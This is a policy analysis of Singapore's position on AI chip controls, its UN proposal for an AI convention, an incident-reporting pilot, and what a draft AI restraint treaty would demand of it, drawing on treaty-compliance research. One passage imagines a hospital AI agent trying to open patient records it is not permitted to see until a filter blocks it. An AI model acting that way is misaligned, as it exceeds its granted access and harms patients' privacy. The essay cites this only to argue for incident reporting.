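Wong also said that the government knows "exactly" how data centres in Singapore use their chips, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. Such a register would be useful to an AI treaty, much as Singapore's account of its nuclear material is useful to the IAEA. But he does not seem to have explained how the tracking works, and nobody outside the government seems to have checked it. The tracking also covers only the small share of chips that stay in Singapore.

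His offer to help American officials carry out checks has a precedent in the June 2025 visit to Megaspeed, when they were checking compliance with American law. Many states would find such a visit harder to accept than an inspection by the IAEA or OPCW, which Singapore has joined and which check duties it has accepted. The visit is therefore fairly good evidence that Singapore would let treaty inspectors into AI companies, though it can refuse the next American request and has a strong commercial reason not to. On the day of Wong's first remarks, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, discussed continued access to American technology with the head of BIS.

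### Unilateral controls and treaty duties

In February 2025 the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said that Singapore has no legal obligation to enforce a single government's export controls but will follow internationally agreed ones. Singapore's record on UN sanctions and control lists fits this distinction fairly well.

There is also a practical argument for the distinction. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a licensing scheme for AI chips that covered most of the world. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the scheme. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for some chip sales to China, and ten months later BIS tightened the rules for Singapore. A government that had promised to enforce whatever Washington required would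 have had to change course four times in under two years, without a vote on any of the changes. Under a treaty, Singapore would usually have a say in such changes, and the United States would have duties too.

But the distinction explains only why Singapore has no duty to act. Singapore restricts some trade with Russia without a UN resolution, so it could also restrict chip shipments to China. It probably wants to avoid taking sides against China, a major trading partner, and to keep its business as a trade hub. An agreement that both the United States and China had joined would remove most of the political objection, but Singapore could still lose trade.

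### Whether Singapore has been too lax

In January 2025, before Singapore's police had made any arrests, US lawmakers singled the country out in a letter urging strict licensing for countries unwilling to crack down on shipments to China. The November 2026 rule put part of their proposal into effect. Critics of Singapore can point to the 14 months between the first charges and the next, and to the stern warning given to someone who the police said had knowingly misled them.

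Singapore's government replies that it opened its investigation on its own initiative, has charged people and companies, and cannot follow servers beyond its borders without foreign help. It says it treated the former Megaspeed chief executive as it had treated people in similar cases, and Wong said there was no basis for prosecuting her further. The strongest part of the reply is the point about evidence held abroad. The claim of initiative is weaker, because an independent investigation can still be largely a response to pressure. The raids came about a month after the lawmakers' letter, during a public American inquiry into whether DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had obtained restricted chips through Singapore.

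The United States was also slow to act, so if slowness shows a lack of will, it counts against both governments. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but BIS took another 17 months to blacklist the company. The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* reports that a Republican senator and the US Treasury secretary both criticised the delay. It also reports that Washington had held off listing more than 100 other companies, including DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

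The charge that Singapore was lax seems partly fair for the years before 2025, when billions of dollars of hardware were already moving under Singapore companies' names and no public case had appeared. The charge is harder to sustain for Singapore's handling of the server case since then. It is too early to judge the Megaspeed case, because the police have not finished investigating and the most important records may be in Malaysia or the United States.

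## Singapore's proposal for an AI convention, and what a restraint agreement would ask of it

Singapore will not enforce another country's controls on AI chips, but its ministers say it will follow internationally agreed rules. No such rules exist yet for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In September 2026 Singapore suggested that UN members consider writing such rules. It also said it was too late to halt AI development, so its proposal falls short of a binding AI restraint agreement.

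### What Balakrishnan proposed at the UN

Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan told the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2026 that countries must "explore all options, including the idea of a UN framework convention on AI safeguards", according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*. A framework convention sets principles and institutions first and leaves detailed duties to later protocols. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* compares the idea to the UN's climate convention. Governments agreed on that treaty in 1992 but did not add binding emission targets for richer countries until five years later, so joining it committed a state to very little at first.

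Balakrishnan also said that countries might need an international institution for AI with some of the functions of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which manages global telecommunications, and the IAEA. The press accounts differ on why he named the IAEA. CNA describes the IAEA as a body that conducts verification, while the passage quoted in The Straits Times mentions only "setting common technical standards". This matters because states can ignore a technical standard more easily than an inspector. Singapore has at least agreed to explore verification, in a leaders' statement that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong joined five days earlier.

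Balakrishnan was worried about people losing control of autonomous systems, rogue actors using AI to make weapons of mass destruction, and political and economic upheaval. He wanted rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems can do, and ways for people to step in when those systems go wrong. He thought scientific cooperation, for example on comparable tests and fast reporting of serious incidents across borders, could start even while governments disagreed about rules.

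"It is too late to call for a halt," he said, citing superpower rivalry and the money at stake for companies that already have frontier models. He told reporters afterwards that it was too early to conclude whether a convention was necessary. Singapore has proposed that governments discuss a convention, but it does not seem to have published a draft. As with the nuclear ban treaty, its support for a discussion is weak evidence that it would sign any resulting agreement.

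### The leaders' statement on frontier AI

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the statement on 21 September. The full text is in President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders make three requests:

- companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation;
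- governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents;
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

The Straits Times reported that the statement calls for binding government oversight, but the word "binding" does not appear in the text. The closest term is "mandatory", which appears in the request to companies, but the leaders do not say who would require testing or punish a company that skipped it. A government could endorse every line, explore the idea of an institution, and then decide against it. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) also notes that the statement creates no agency and sets no thresholds.

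The statement launched with 22 signatories from 20 countries, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), and Wong was one of them. Singapore was the only signatory from East, South or Southeast Asia. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* calls it the only Asian country involved, but the list also includes Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. By late October, 31 countries and the European Union had endorsed the statement, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *前沿AI具风险 黄循财总理建议各国开展事故通报试点计划*, but the United States and China had not.

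Singapore usually commits to treaties late, but here it signed on the first day, without its neighbours or either AI superpower. It probably did so because signing placed no burden on it, since no company in Singapore had to change anything. Its early signature is evidence that it wants to help shape AI rules, but only weak evidence that it would accept demanding ones.

### The incident-reporting pilot

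Wong made a more concrete proposal on 28 October, at an online meeting that Stubb and Støre held to follow up the statement. He suggested a pilot in which interested countries and other parties would share reports of AI incidents. According to the Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, participants would agree on categories of incident and on what information to share, then work out how to collect and exchange it securely. They would use the pilot to find practical difficulties before considering a wider framework.

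Wong took aviation as his example, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. He said that most information about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although governments and businesses that use the models also encounter serious failures. Suppose an AI agent at a Singapore hospital tries to open patient records it has no permission to see, and a filter blocks it. Nobody is harmed, so the hospital may have no duty to tell anyone. Under the pilot, hospitals abroad that use the same model could learn of the attempt. Singapore is well placed to contribute such reports because it uses frontier models much more than it builds them.

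Participation would be voluntary, according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*. Wong wanted small groups of countries to lead the practical work and advised against building an "elaborate new international architecture" from the start. Lianhe Zaobao reports that he also wanted participants to respect legitimate security concerns and commercially sensitive information, which would leave companies considerable room to withhold details.

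Like the Proliferation Security Initiative, the pilot is voluntary and informal. Wong did not drop the idea of a convention. In a social media post reported in The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*, he wrote of building confidence "before moving towards a wider framework". But if a convention has to wait for a successful pilot, binding rules are probably years away.

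Other governments may move faster on the voluntary part. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 9 November governments and AI companies pledged in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. It is unclear whether Singapore joined.

### A written draft of a restraint treaty

No government has published a draft treaty that would limit AI development, so the duties below come from a draft by researchers who want one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, argues that using present methods to build superintelligence, which it defines as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would probably lead to human extinction. Four of its staff wrote the draft, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial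 Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets it out with a commentary on each article. The draft has fifteen articles, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). An earlier draft by other researchers, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The obligations in the MIRI draft are probably close to the heaviest that a restraint treaty would place on Singapore. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses and accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet. Negotiators would probably weaken the draft, and they might adopt it in stages, as the four researchers suggest, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Wong's pilot would fit that first stage.

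The draft measures the computation used to train a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. It measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. A new international body would run the system day to day, under a council that would at first consist only of the United States and China.

| Duty in the draft | Who would act in Singapore | What exists already | What would be new |
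|---|---|---|---|
| No training above 10²⁴ FLOP; prior approval above 10²² | Companies, universities and agencies that train models | An AI Safety Institute that develops tests | A law limiting training |
| Declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days, then update the register every 90 days | Data centre operators, through a national authority | Government tracking of how data centres use chips | An international register with serial numbers |
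| Give 14 days' notice of chip transfers and wait for approval | Traders and freight companies | Strategic Goods (Control) Act; Singapore Customs | Approval by an outside body |
| Accept continuous monitoring of chip use | Data centre operators | Short visits by foreign inspectors to other industries | Permanent monitoring on site |
| Ban research that would advance superintelligence | Universities and laboratories | Controls on sending sensitive technology abroad | A research regulator with penalties |
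| Admit challenge inspectors within 24 hours | The government and the site's owner | Warrants under the chemical weapons act | The same powers for data centres |

### Limits on training

The ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would have little direct effect on Singapore. It targets models such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about three times that much computation to train. Balakrishnan has said that Southeast Asia is unlikely to compete with the United States and China in developing frontier models, according to IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026).

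The threshold for prior approval, 10²² FLOP, is a hundred times lower and could affect Singapore more. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (adjustable number) for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens would need about 4.2 × 10²² FLOP. A Singapore university that wanted to train a model of that size for Southeast Asian languages would have to submit all its code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors would then have to come to the data centre and approve the run in writing, and either country's inspectors could refuse. The university could use only training techniques on an approved list.

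Companies that adapt existing models would mostly stay below the threshold. By the same rule of thumb, a company could train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 24 billion tokens of its own text before needing approval, and few companies would use that much.

Singapore's domestic AI rules are largely voluntary, so Parliament would probably have to pass a new law with offences and penalties to enforce a restraint agreement. The country's AI Safety Institute helps develop evaluation tools and common practices, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*, but it is not a licensing authority. The government has preferred to encourage experiments. The Straits Times' *Address concerns over AI’s impact on jobs and livelihoods* quotes Wong on creating "regulatory sandboxes and test beds" that would bring AI products to market faster.

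### Declaring chip clusters

The register would list the location, type, quantity and any available serial numbers of the chips in every covered cluster. Private owners could keep their chips, but owners of small clusters might have to move them into a larger facility and use them remotely. The draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster from an international airport within 12 hours, which would be easy in Singapore.

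Singapore already collects information of this kind for its chemical and nuclear treaties, and a chip register would need a similar national authority. The digital ministry is a plausible choice, since Singapore Customs deals mainly with goods that cross the border. Wong says the government already knows how data centres in Singapore use their chips. If so, the main change would be letting foreigners check the figures.

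The number of sites would probably be larger than under the chemical treaty, where fewer than 60 companies needed licences in 1999. Nvidia's physical deliveries to Singapore were worth very roughly $1.2 billion in the year to January 2025. At the price Scher and colleagues give, about $500,000 for 16 H100s, that would have bought around 38,000 chips, enough for about 380 sites averaging 100 chips each, or about 40 sites averaging 1,000. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of several, because some of those chips later left Singapore and newer chips are more expensive and more powerful.

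The threshold could also change quickly. In an emergency, the head of the international body could lower it at once for 30 days, and the two council members could then make the change permanent. Singapore has usually taken months to update its chemical and export control lists. To keep up, Parliament could write the law to cover the agreement as amended, as it did in the radiation law of 2007.

### Moving chips through the port

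Traders who need a transhipment permit in Singapore must apply at least five working days before loading. The draft would require 14 days' notice and the international body's approval for any transfer of AI chips within or between countries, and inspectors could watch the transfer. A container of AI chips that spends three days in Singapore between ships would need approval well before it arrived. The government would also have to add AI chips to its control list if they are not already on it.

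The draft is less clear about ports. Under it, the sending and receiving states would coordinate the chips' route and custody, but a state where the chips only change ships would have no specific task. This would be a large gap for Singapore. Unless negotiators filled it, smugglers could exploit the transhipment stop much as smugglers of other goods do now.

Sales invoiced through Singapore are another weak point, since most chips billed there never enter the country. The draft bans unauthorised sales as well as transfers, but the sales ban covers only the member states themselves, whereas the article on training expressly covers companies too. Given the Chinpo Shipping judgment, Parliament would have to state explicitly that a Singapore trader who invoices a buyer in another country needs approval, even if the chips never enter Singapore.

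The draft presumes approval for chip sales between members and refusal for sales to anyone else. It would also require authorisation to sell non-members ordinary chips made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology, the kind found in phones and many other products. That rule could put a great deal of Singapore's electronics trade under licence if only a few dozen states joined, but it would hardly matter if nearly every state did.

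Refusing chips to countries outside the treaty is a stronger version of the trade restrictions that made it costly to stay out of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Singapore could not easily remain a data centre hub without new AI chips, so it would probably face strong pressure to join, regardless of its view of the treaty's aims.

### Monitoring, research and challenge inspections

Monitoring would be the largest change for data centre operators. The draft allows for resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors could rerun a declared job to check whether the results matched. If these methods could not provide enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. The draft also leaves room for devices that would let the council disable chips remotely.

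Foreign inspectors have so far made only short visits to Singapore, and the American chip checks that Wong has offered to help with would probably be short too. The draft would allow more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites, but operators would still want stronger protection for customers' data than the chemical weapons act gives companies' secrets.

The research ban would be the hardest duty to reconcile with Singapore's current law. The strategic goods act exempts public-domain technology and basic research, but the draft would forbid members to fund, host, teach or publish banned research. That includes work that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. A domestic agency would impose penalties, and the United States and China could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Medical, robotics and other specialised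 research could continue, including much of the work Singapore says it cares about most.

The challenge inspection rules are fairly close to what Singapore has accepted elsewhere. A member with credible information could ask for an inspection, and Singapore would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision. Singapore could reject individual inspectors, as it can under its safeguards agreement with the IAEA, and would face no more than 20 inspections a year. A warrant procedure like the one in the chemical weapons act could probably meet the 24-hour deadline.

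The decision to hold a challenge inspection might bother Singapore more, because only the United States and China would vote on it and each could veto it. The two would also set policy, and either could block the technical body's decisions. They would pay the regular budget too, which is some compensation. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects where AI power lies and that a small council can react faster. They expect the council to expand, but probably to states with significant power or leverage over AI.

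Balakrishnan told the UN that any durable approach must give every state a meaningful stake, including those without "the most advanced models, the deepest pockets or the largest set of armaments". Singapore has accepted unequal terms under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has also served on the IAEA's Board, and it would probably press for a similar role in an AI treaty.

### One data centre measured against the threshold

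Suppose a Singapore company runs customer-service chatbots on two servers in a commercial data centre, each with eight H100 chips. The draft covers clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, so these two servers alone would not be covered. But suppose another tenant in the building has a third server of the same kind. The draft counts chips in the same place together and gives three such servers "residing in the same building" as an example of a covered cluster, without mentioning who owns them. The building's operator would therefore have to declare a cluster that neither tenant wholly owned and that might have cost only about $750,000.

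If the agreement took effect on 1 January 2030, Singapore would have until 1 May to register the cluster and until 30 July to update the entry. If the chatbot company then wanted to move one server across the island, the government would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval.

Such a small cluster could hardly threaten the ban. The table scales up the draft's figures for 16 chips, which assume that the chips run at half their maximum speed. The last row shows a cluster just below the limit in the American rule of November 2026 on renting computing power to Chinese companies.

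| Cluster | Position under the draft | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s (two servers) | At the limit, not covered | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 24 H100s (three servers) | Covered | 4.9 days | 16 months |
| 757 H100s | Covered, at 47 times the limit | 3.7 hours | 15 days |

The last row shows why the draft's limit is so low. A data centre that stayed just under the American threshold could finish a banned training run in about two weeks. The three-server cluster would need well over a year, so the main reason to burden its operator would be to stop someone from combining many small clusters. Negotiators could raise the limit to 100 chips and avoid much of the paperwork, but a cluster of that size could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months.

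### Safeguards Singapore wants and limits it has rejected

Singapore's ministers spoke about AI safety often enough in the autumn of 2026 to make their position fairly clear.

| Measure | Singapore's position |
|---|---|
| Testing and independent evaluation before deployment | Endorsed |
| Sharing incident reports | Proposed |
| Limits on what autonomous systems can do | Proposed |
| Extra safeguards once a model crosses a capability threshold | Supported |
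| An international institution that can verify compliance | Willing to explore |
| A halt to AI development | Rejected |
| Training limits, an international chip register or a research ban | No known position |

Everything Singapore has supported would let development continue. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, gave the most detail on the fourth measure in a speech on 24 September. According to The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026), he said countries should agree on when additional safeguards take effect, such as controlling access to dangerous capabilities, restricting the tools a model can reach, and ensuring operators can intervene. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, a training run can be illegal because of its size, whatever the model turns out to do.

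The two approaches overlap. The draft would let the international body pause a monitored training run if the model showed worrying capabilities, which is similar to the mechanisms for intervention that Balakrishnan wanted. A chip register and inspections could also support a treaty that only required testing, because inspectors would need to know where large models were being trained. Singapore might accept much of the draft's verification while opposing its training limits.

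How firmly Singapore opposes those limits depends on its reasons. Balakrishnan gave the UN two, rivalry and money, which would make a halt hard to achieve but do not make it undesirable. Both would be much weaker if the United States and China agreed on a limit. But the day before he spoke to the UN, he said at the Asia Society in New York that "I'm not a believer in putting a halt to AI development" and that he did not even believe in "just putting the brakes on AI". These remarks suggest that he would not want limits even if they were achievable, though "just" may mean only that brakes are not enough by themselves, since he also told the UN that a fast car needs good brakes.

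Singapore's economic plans also emphasise using AI. Tan said that the country should become "exceptionally good" at turning AI capability into economic and social value instead of accumulating capacity. Wong said in his National Day speech that disruption would not make Singapore hold back on new technologies, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *NDR 2026 Focuses on Resilience and Technology* (2026). Under a training limit, Singapore's companies could still use existing models, since the draft lets data centres keep running them, but they would lose the better models they expected to buy from others.

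Singapore would therefore be giving up future improvements in AI, and it is hard to say how highly the government values them against the risks. Balakrishnan called loss of control "a very real risk" and said that anyone who claimed absolute control of an AI's kill switch was fooling the listener. He opposes a halt, apparently because he thinks safeguards can keep pace with development, so a serious AI accident might change Singapore's position more than another country's signature would.

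## What the cases have in common, and how far a treaty record predicts the next treaty

Singapore has never had to decide whether to join a treaty limiting AI development, so a forecast has to be based on its other decisions. The table compares the main ones by burden, speed, domestic law and outside inspection. The last two columns show the major powers' position at the time and whether the rules were the same for every state.

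| Instrument | Burden on Singapore | Singapore's response | Domestic law | Outside inspection | Major powers' support | Same rules for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and safeguards agreement | Very light | Ratified after 6 years | Radiation controls | IAEA, largely suspended until 2008 | US, Soviet Union and Britain, not China | No |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Very light | Ratified after 3 years | Act 30 years later | None | US, Soviet Union and Britain, not China | Yes |
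| Chemical Weapons Convention | Light to moderate | Ratified after 4 years | Act 3 years later | OPCW, including private plants | US and China | Yes |
| Southeast Asian zone treaty | Light | Ratified after 1 year | None named | At a neighbour's request | None signed its protocol | Yes |
| Nuclear test ban treaty | Very light | Ratified after 3 years | None named | Only once in force | US and China signed but did not ratify | Yes |
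| Additional Protocol | Light | Ratified after 2½ years | Act 9 months earlier | IAEA, with wider access | US and China | No |
| SUA Protocol | Modest | Not signed after 21 years | – | Ship boarding, with consent | US from 2015, not China | Yes |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Modest | Signed, unratified after nearly 12 years | Existing acts | None | China from 2020, not the US | Yes |
| Nuclear ban treaty | Light on paper | Abstained, not signed | – | IAEA | None | Yes |
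| Proliferation Security Initiative | Light | Endorsed within about 2 years | None required | None | US, not China | Yes, but not binding |
| Resolution 1540 | Light | Bound at once | Act already in force | None | US and China | Yes |
| American chip controls | Potentially heavy | Declined to enforce | Fraud law | American checks offered | US only | No |

### A weak pattern

The first nine rows are treaties, and Singapore is a party to six of them. The clearest pattern is that Singapore accepted its two most intrusive inspection systems, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Additional Protocol, when the United States and China both supported them. It has not joined three treaties that the two governments either both stayed out of or took opposite sides on.

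Several cases do not fit the pattern. Singapore ratified the zone treaty although none of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states had signed its protocol. It ratified the test ban two years after the US Senate rejected it. It also joined the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention years before China did, though China mattered much less to Singapore in the 1970s than it does now.

Knowing whether Washington supports a treaty adds little to a forecast of whether Singapore will join. A forecaster who assumed that Singapore joins when Washington supports a treaty and stays out otherwise would have been right about six of the nine treaties, the same number as one who assumed that Singapore always joins. The first forecaster would have been wrong about the zone treaty, the test ban and the SUA Protocol. This count treats the Arms Trade Treaty as unsupported, because the United States said in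 2019 that it would not ratify it.

Singapore joined both of the unequal treaties, the NPT and the Additional Protocol, but only four of the seven that treat states alike. The last column therefore does not support the idea that Singapore insists on equal treatment.

Timing might matter more, since Singapore has ratified all six of the older treaties in the table but none of the three that governments have adopted since 2005. It may have become more cautious, or the newer treaties may have had less support from the major powers. The pattern could also be chance, because the table covers few treaties and none on subjects such as trade or the environment. Singapore did join the convention on protecting nuclear material in 2014, which is some evidence that it has not stopped joining treaties.

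The burden column is the least useful for prediction because it hardly varies. Every treaty Singapore joined required fairly little of it, and the one potentially heavy demand came from a single foreign government. Political scientists and lawyers have argued for decades about what a record like this can show.

### Why states usually keep their promises

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued in *On Compliance* that states generally intend to comply with the treaties they join. They did not claim to have measured this, and said compliance is hard to count because it is unclear how to weigh Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait against its unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. They gave three reasons to find the claim plausible and treated it as a working assumption that helps in designing better treaties.

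One reason governments comply with treaties is that officials have little time. Once a government has adopted a rule, following it is easier than weighing its advantages and disadvantages again each week, and an official who proposes breaking it has to persuade everyone else. A second reason is that states help write the treaties they join and can refuse those that don't suit them. The third is that governments, like people, mostly accept that they ought to obey the law.

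On this view, most lapses are not deliberate. Some happen because the text is ambiguous, some because a treaty sets goals that take years to reach, and some because governments lack the capacity to comply. Even a poor government can refrain from testing nuclear bombs in the atmosphere, but cutting sulphur dioxide requires changing the behaviour of power companies and drivers, which takes laws, money and competent regulators.

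Singapore's promises not to build weapons are like the atmospheric test ban, since the government can keep them by doing nothing. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Additional Protocol are more like the pollution treaty because they require the government to regulate private companies, as an AI restraint agreement would. Singapore has passed laws and trained inspectors for both the Convention and the Protocol. Chayes and Chayes thought this sort of competence determined whether a willing state complied.

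Their point about ambiguity is less comforting. They describe how American lawyers in the Nixon years dealt with a rule against import quotas by having Japanese steel companies limit their sales "voluntarily". It was debatable whether this broke the rule. Singapore also pays close attention to its exact obligations. For example, it says it will not enforce American chip controls but will not help companies evade them. If an AI treaty were unclear about transhipment, Singapore could do very little to control it and still claim to comply. However, Singapore has often done more than the nuclear and chemical treaties required.

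### The objection that treaties ask too little

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states generally comply with treaties but denied that this shows much about cooperation. They compared treaties to the music that school orchestras choose. Orchestras that rehearse little can make as few mistakes as those that rehearse a lot if they switch to easier music, so their similar performance doesn't show that rehearsals are useless. In the same way, states choose which treaties to write and join, and they avoid ones they expect to break.

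Depth of cooperation, the treaty equivalent of a musical piece's difficulty, is how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A model of two countries that each start with tariffs of 100% shows why depth matters. The more both cut their tariffs, the more either gains by cheating, so deeper cuts need longer punishments to deter cheating. Under the model's assumptions, two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a cut of 5%, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

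The evidence comes partly from arms control. The SALT II agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union limited launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Environmental treaties provide a similar example, since most cuts in ozone-depleting gases came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. By contrast, the naval treaty that the major powers negotiated in Washington after the First World War required a lot of its members, and they cheated a lot. One Japanese battleship was 95% heavier than Japan had announced.

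Downs and colleagues conceded that some deep agreements had worked without much enforcement, such as the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles in Europe. They suspected that the collapse of the Soviet Union had made these agreements easier to keep than they looked. They may be right, but this explanation makes their theory harder to disprove, because one can nearly always find a reason why an apparently deep treaty was shallow.

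Their argument applies strongly to Singapore. By their measure, the NPT, the biological convention, the test ban and most of the zone treaty had almost no depth for a state that never wanted the weapons. Singapore's perfect record of keeping these promises is no evidence that it would keep one that required real sacrifice.

### Whether treaties screen states or constrain them

If mainly states already willing to comply join a treaty, they might have behaved just as well without it. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tested this on Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, which commits states that accept it not to restrict payments abroad for trade and other current transactions.

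She used data that the political scientist Beth Simmons had compiled on up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. States that had accepted the article restricted payments in 26% of the yearly observations, compared with 76% for the others. After controlling for measurable differences, such as economic growth and use of IMF loans, Simmons had found that accepting the article made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely, and had concluded that states were protecting their reputations.

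But the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% about four years before they accepted the article. From then until they signed, they behaved much like states that were already bound. This is probably partly because the IMF usually urged governments to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions.

To separate the treaty's effect from the type of state that signs, von Stein estimated three equations together:

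- propensity to sign = θ + wγ + μ
- a signatory's propensity to restrict payments = αₛ + xₛβₛ + εₛ
- a non-signatory's propensity to restrict payments = αₙ + xₙβₙ + εₙ

Here w and x are measured conditions, γ and β are their weights, and θ and α are baselines. The terms μ and ε cover what the researcher cannot measure, such as a government's commitment to open trade. If μ and εₛ move in opposite directions, the governments most eager to sign for these unmeasured reasons are also the least likely to restrict payments. A researcher making an ordinary comparison would then mistake their good behaviour for an effect of the treaty.

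Her estimates fit that story. The correlation between μ and εₛ was −0.53. For non-signatories it was −0.34, which was not statistically significant. After this correction, the treaty made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in the first year after a state had lifted them. It had almost no effect from the second year on, whereas Simmons's model put the second-year effect at 23 points. She inferred that Article VIII works mainly as a screening device, because joining takes enough effort to deter states that do not intend to comply.

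*The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins 2005) disputed this in the same issue of the journal. It argued that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time, so evidence of screening does not refute constraint. It also objected that von Stein's method relies on strong assumptions about the statistical distribution of the unmeasured factors, and said that selection bias explained little of the difference between the two sets of results. The first objection seems clearly right logically. The technical dispute is harder to settle, and either way the study covers only one article of one economic treaty.

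If treaties screen their members, meaning that states join only when they are ready to comply, then Singapore's signature on an AI treaty would be good evidence that it meant to carry the treaty out. It would be weaker evidence of lasting compliance, since a state that complied because it wanted to anyway might stop if its interests changed, whereas a state that felt bound might continue.

Singapore's conduct looks more like screening, in which states join treaties they would have complied with anyway, than constraint. It had its export control law before Resolution 1540 and its radiation law before it ratified the Additional Protocol. There seems to be no known occasion when Singapore badly wanted to break one of its weapons treaties, so the record cannot show whether a treaty would hold it back. A decision to build a nuclear reactor might be a mild test.

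### Which commitments cost Singapore something

A few of Singapore's decisions placed some burden on it, mainly the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Additional Protocol and the ban on trade with North Korea. They led Singapore to act differently than it otherwise would have, but none of them threatened an important industry.

The American chip controls were different, because enforcing them fully could have been expensive, and Singapore refused. They were also the only case in which one foreign government wrote the rules. If Singapore objects mainly to that, as it says, it might accept an equally expensive treaty, but it might not if the real objection was the expense. One case is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and this is probably the largest gap in the record.

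A low burden seems to make Singapore more likely to join a treaty, but there also has to be some benefit from joining. If a low burden were enough, Singapore would probably have joined the Arms Trade Treaty and the SUA Protocol by now.

### What predicts joining

The most likely benefit is trade. Lupu (2016), in *Why Do States Join Some Universal Treaties but Not Others?*, studied treaties on many subjects that are open to all states. He mapped states by which treaties they had joined, placing those with similar choices close together, and looked for what explained their positions. Trade was the clearest and most consistent predictor, including for many treaties unrelated to economics.

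Trade could help explain why Singapore treated the Chemical Weapons Convention, which restricts trade with non-members, differently from the Arms Trade Treaty, which does not. It is a less convincing explanation for the test ban, which brought Singapore no obvious commercial gain. An average across many states is also only a rough guide to what one state will do.

Lupu's method supports the general idea of learning from a treaty record. *Guest Post by Yon Lupu* compares treaty decisions to roll-call votes in a legislature. A senator's past votes reveal preferences that help predict the next vote, and a state's past choices similarly reveal which types of treaty it prefers. However, a senator's votes on farm subsidies predict the next vote on farm subsidies fairly well but are a poor guide to a new issue that divides the parties differently, and an AI restraint agreement might be such an issue.

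Malaysia adopted a comprehensive export control law only in 2010, six years after the world learned that a factory near Kuala Lumpur had made parts for Libya's nuclear programme. It seems to have acted mainly because its leadership had changed and the United States offered political and economic rewards. Singapore's law took effect in 2003, before the factory was exposed. Both countries wanted good trade relations with the West, but Singapore appears to have needed less persuasion, perhaps because its economy depends more on foreign firms trusting its port.

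Herzog (2025) argues in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* that legally renouncing nuclear weapons burdens every state, even one that has none, because nobody can predict its security decades ahead. This applies to some extent to Singapore, which is small and has larger neighbours. But Singapore has no fuel cycle and nowhere to test a bomb, so the option it gave up was probably worth little. Herzog's argument should therefore only slightly raise the estimate of the NPT's burden on Singapore, which starts near zero.

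Inspection does not seem to deter Singapore from joining treaties. It accepted inspection by the IAEA and the OPCW, but has not ratified the Arms Trade Treaty, which has no inspectors. Inspection may not deter other states either. In environmental agreements, monitoring and enforcement clauses do not appear to reduce membership, while financial help and dispute settlement procedures tend to increase it. Negotiators who wanted Singapore in an AI treaty would therefore probably gain little by weakening inspection and more by offering access to chips or a say in disputes.

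### How an AI agreement would differ

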